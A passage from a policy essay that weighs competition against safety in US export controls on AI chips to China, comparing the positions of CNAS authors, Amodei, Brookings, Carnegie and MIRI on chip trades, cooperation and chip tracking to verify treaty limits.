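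Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh those factors. This is a serious problem for Amodei's plan, because if American companies keep part of their lead to stay ahead of China, they cannot also use that part to proceed more cautiously.

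CNAS has had contact with this debate through Richard Fontaine, who commented on a draft of Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay that called for expanding the chip controls and for mandatory safety tests of advanced models. Egan and Sanders object to H200 sales because the sales would shrink the American lead, but they do not say whether any of that lead should be used to develop AI more cautiously. Stokes takes no position on this in his recommendations either.

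### Chips in exchange for an agreement

A government that controls chips can also offer them in a negotiation. The H200 decision earned Washington a quarter of the sales revenue, which neither extends the American lead nor makes AI safer. A December commentary from CNAS (2025) said the sales directly contradicted the administration's own goal of "technological preeminence". Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* accuses the administration of "auctioning access to the highest bidder" without a coherent strategy.

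How much the United States should demand for its chips depends on whether its aim is competition or safety. Suppose China offered to lift its limits on rare earths in exchange for 100,000 H200s. Someone concerned with competition would ask whether American industry and weapons makers would gain more from the minerals than China would gain from the chips. Someone concerned with safety would see little benefit in the minerals and would worry about the chips, because a cluster of that size could do 10²⁶ calculations in about a month.

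Suppose China offered to let inspectors verify that none of its developers trained a model above an agreed size. Someone concerned with safety might allow the export of many chips in exchange, since the inspections would prevent China from using them in the most dangerous training runs. But China's companies and armed forces could still use the chips to run existing models, so someone concerned with competition would want much more in return, especially if the agreement also limited American developers.

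Any such exchange is risky because the buyer keeps the chips if the agreement collapses. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues against formal agreements because violations are easy to commit and hard to detect. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of navies between the world wars, as a case where one country left and built what it wanted while the others remained constrained. The United States could reduce the risk by delivering chips in instalments or renting them, though China would keep any model it had already trained.

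Singer (2026), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, rejects deals that trade chips for safety. In the US-China talks on AI in 2024, China wanted the United States to lift its controls. But the H200s held up in Hong Kong show that Beijing does not value every American chip enough to let companies import it. To win a concession that Beijing is reluctant to make, Washington might have to offer better chips or the machines that produce them, the goods CNAS authors most want to withhold.

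Washington could also threaten to tighten the controls. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to encourage a deal that binds both countries. Their proposal is hard to combine with Amodei's condition that the democracies slow down only as far as they can while staying ahead. That condition could work while the United States is slowing down on its own, but an agreement with China might require Washington to give up its guaranteed lead. The AI Overwatch Act would also make the threat less useful, because Congress would already have banned sales of the best chips for at least 18 months.

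In his June essay, Amodei proposed using chips to reward other countries. A coalition of democracies would share chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and deny them to adversaries. Less naturally aligned countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, which would address biological, cyber and autonomy risks and limit the use of AI for repression. To get chips, a country would then have to accept safety rules, but also political commitments that Beijing is unlikely to make.

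Among CNAS authors, Egan and Heim come closest to setting terms for access to chips. Their case for renting chips treats continued access as leverage, but they do not say what Washington should ask for in return. Stokes recommends that American technology not aid China's AI development and that Washington open diplomatic channels with China on AI. Together these recommendations suggest that he puts competition first on chips and would pursue safety talks with Beijing without offering chips in exchange.

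Some of those terms would require the United States to give up little. A commentary posted by CNAS (2024) suggested sharing standards for testing civilian AI with China and leaving security matters out of the talks to make them more candid. Stokes and Remler have since argued for talks on military AI that aim to prevent accidents without setting unrealistic limits on military innovation.

### Whether the controls obstruct cooperation

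Critics of the controls say Beijing will not cooperate on safety with a government that is trying to hold it back. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay further proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI". The technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected, according to Stan, that Amodei accepts that cooperation will eventually be needed while openly trying to widen the American lead. A column in Jewish World Review suggests that Chinese officials already take the risks seriously but still need persuading that AI safety is not "another name for holding China back".

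Their suspicion has some basis. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that around 2021 and 2022 a general concern about AI misuse became a concern about China in particular. The dangers named in the two CNAS smuggling papers narrowed in a similar way between 2023 and 2025.

The controls have not prevented talks altogether. With the controls still in force, Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for more discussions. Chinese research on the dangers of AI has also grown. Singer (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's. China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according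 to the Jewish World Review column.

Talks and research papers are easier to agree on than binding limits, however, and the controls may still make Beijing less willing to accept such limits. Matt Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in July 2026, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now and recommends that each country work on safety separately, in parallel. Chris McGuire, quoted by Brookings, has a more ambitious goal. He wants agreements that place "some constraints" on China's AI and "modest constraints" on America's. According to PYMNTS, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander of Brookings prefer a technical exchange to arms control negotiations. The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to discuss moderating the speed of AI development and the risk of losing control of advanced models.

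Someone concerned only with competition has no reason to trade chip controls for a technical exchange, because the exchange would not make up for a smaller lead. Someone concerned with safety has a harder choice. They have to weigh the delay the controls cause against the chance that loosening them would produce a real agreement. That chance looks small on present evidence, because Beijing has entered talks without any such concession and has not promised any limits.

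### Tracking chips to verify limits on both countries

The tools that CNAS authors proposed against smuggling could also help enforce a treaty. A register of chips and their locations would show how much computing power each declared site has, and how long a forbidden training run would take there. If 10,000 H100s in one cluster need about ten months to do 10²⁶ calculations, inspectors who checked that cluster every few months would have several chances to stop the run. They would still need to know what the chips were doing, because a cluster that serves millions of users can have the same entry in the register as one that is training a new model.

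Verifying a treaty would require cooperation from China that enforcing export controls does not. BIS can require Nvidia's foreign customers to prove where their chips are, but it has no such power over Huawei's chips in China. In a treaty, China would want equivalent information about American data centres and assurance that Washington could not fake the results of a location check run by an American company. Smuggling would be a problem for the treaty as well, because smuggled chips might not appear in anyone's declaration.

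The US and Chinese governments would have to agree on checks that both could trust. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could widen the scope for cooperation by giving each country more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on Tsinghua University's website, Dong calls for scientists from several countries to develop independent checks that do not expose model weights or trade secrets.

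Some CNAS authors are interested in this use of the technology. In June 2026 Fist and Egan discussed the verification tools that AI agreements would need, and the difficulty of building them, in a podcast that CNAS posted as *We Need AI Treaties. This Is How We Get Them*. Egan also wrote *U.S.-China AI Agreements Need Verification, Not Trust* with Ruby Scanlon, a CNAS research associate. Verification can serve either aim. It protects an American lead by making it harder for China to cheat, but it protects safety only if the checks also bind American developers. Fist and Egan's interest in treaties suggests that competition is not the only reason for their work on chips, but it does not show which aim they would put first if a treaty meant the United States would lose its lead.

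Stokes has another use for tracking. He wants the government to develop a technically sophisticated way to monitor the performance of frontier systems and the inputs to AGI, including compute, one of the most important. He also wants officials to run an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The options would include diplomacy, espionage, cyber operations and military strikes on data centres. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, warned that such strikes would risk a war between two nuclear powers.

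Preparing to attack China's data centres is a competition policy that makes a treaty harder to negotiate and could make verified limits less likely. Military planners could use an inspectors' register of China's largest clusters to choose targets, so Beijing would have a strong reason to keep the locations secret. Stokes recognises that the race could increase the risk of military conflict, and he thinks policymakers will have to manage the tension between rivalry and coordination and should not expect to resolve it.

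Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, would put safety ahead of competition. Under their plan, Washington and Beijing would lead a group of countries in limiting the size of training runs and restricting dangerous research until developers could proceed safely. Governments would track chips to verify compliance with the limits, and people could keep using current, safe AI applications. The United States would give up its lead, which Scher and colleagues accept because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous. CNAS authors have proposed many of the tools this agreement would need, but on chips they recommend using those tools to keep China behind.
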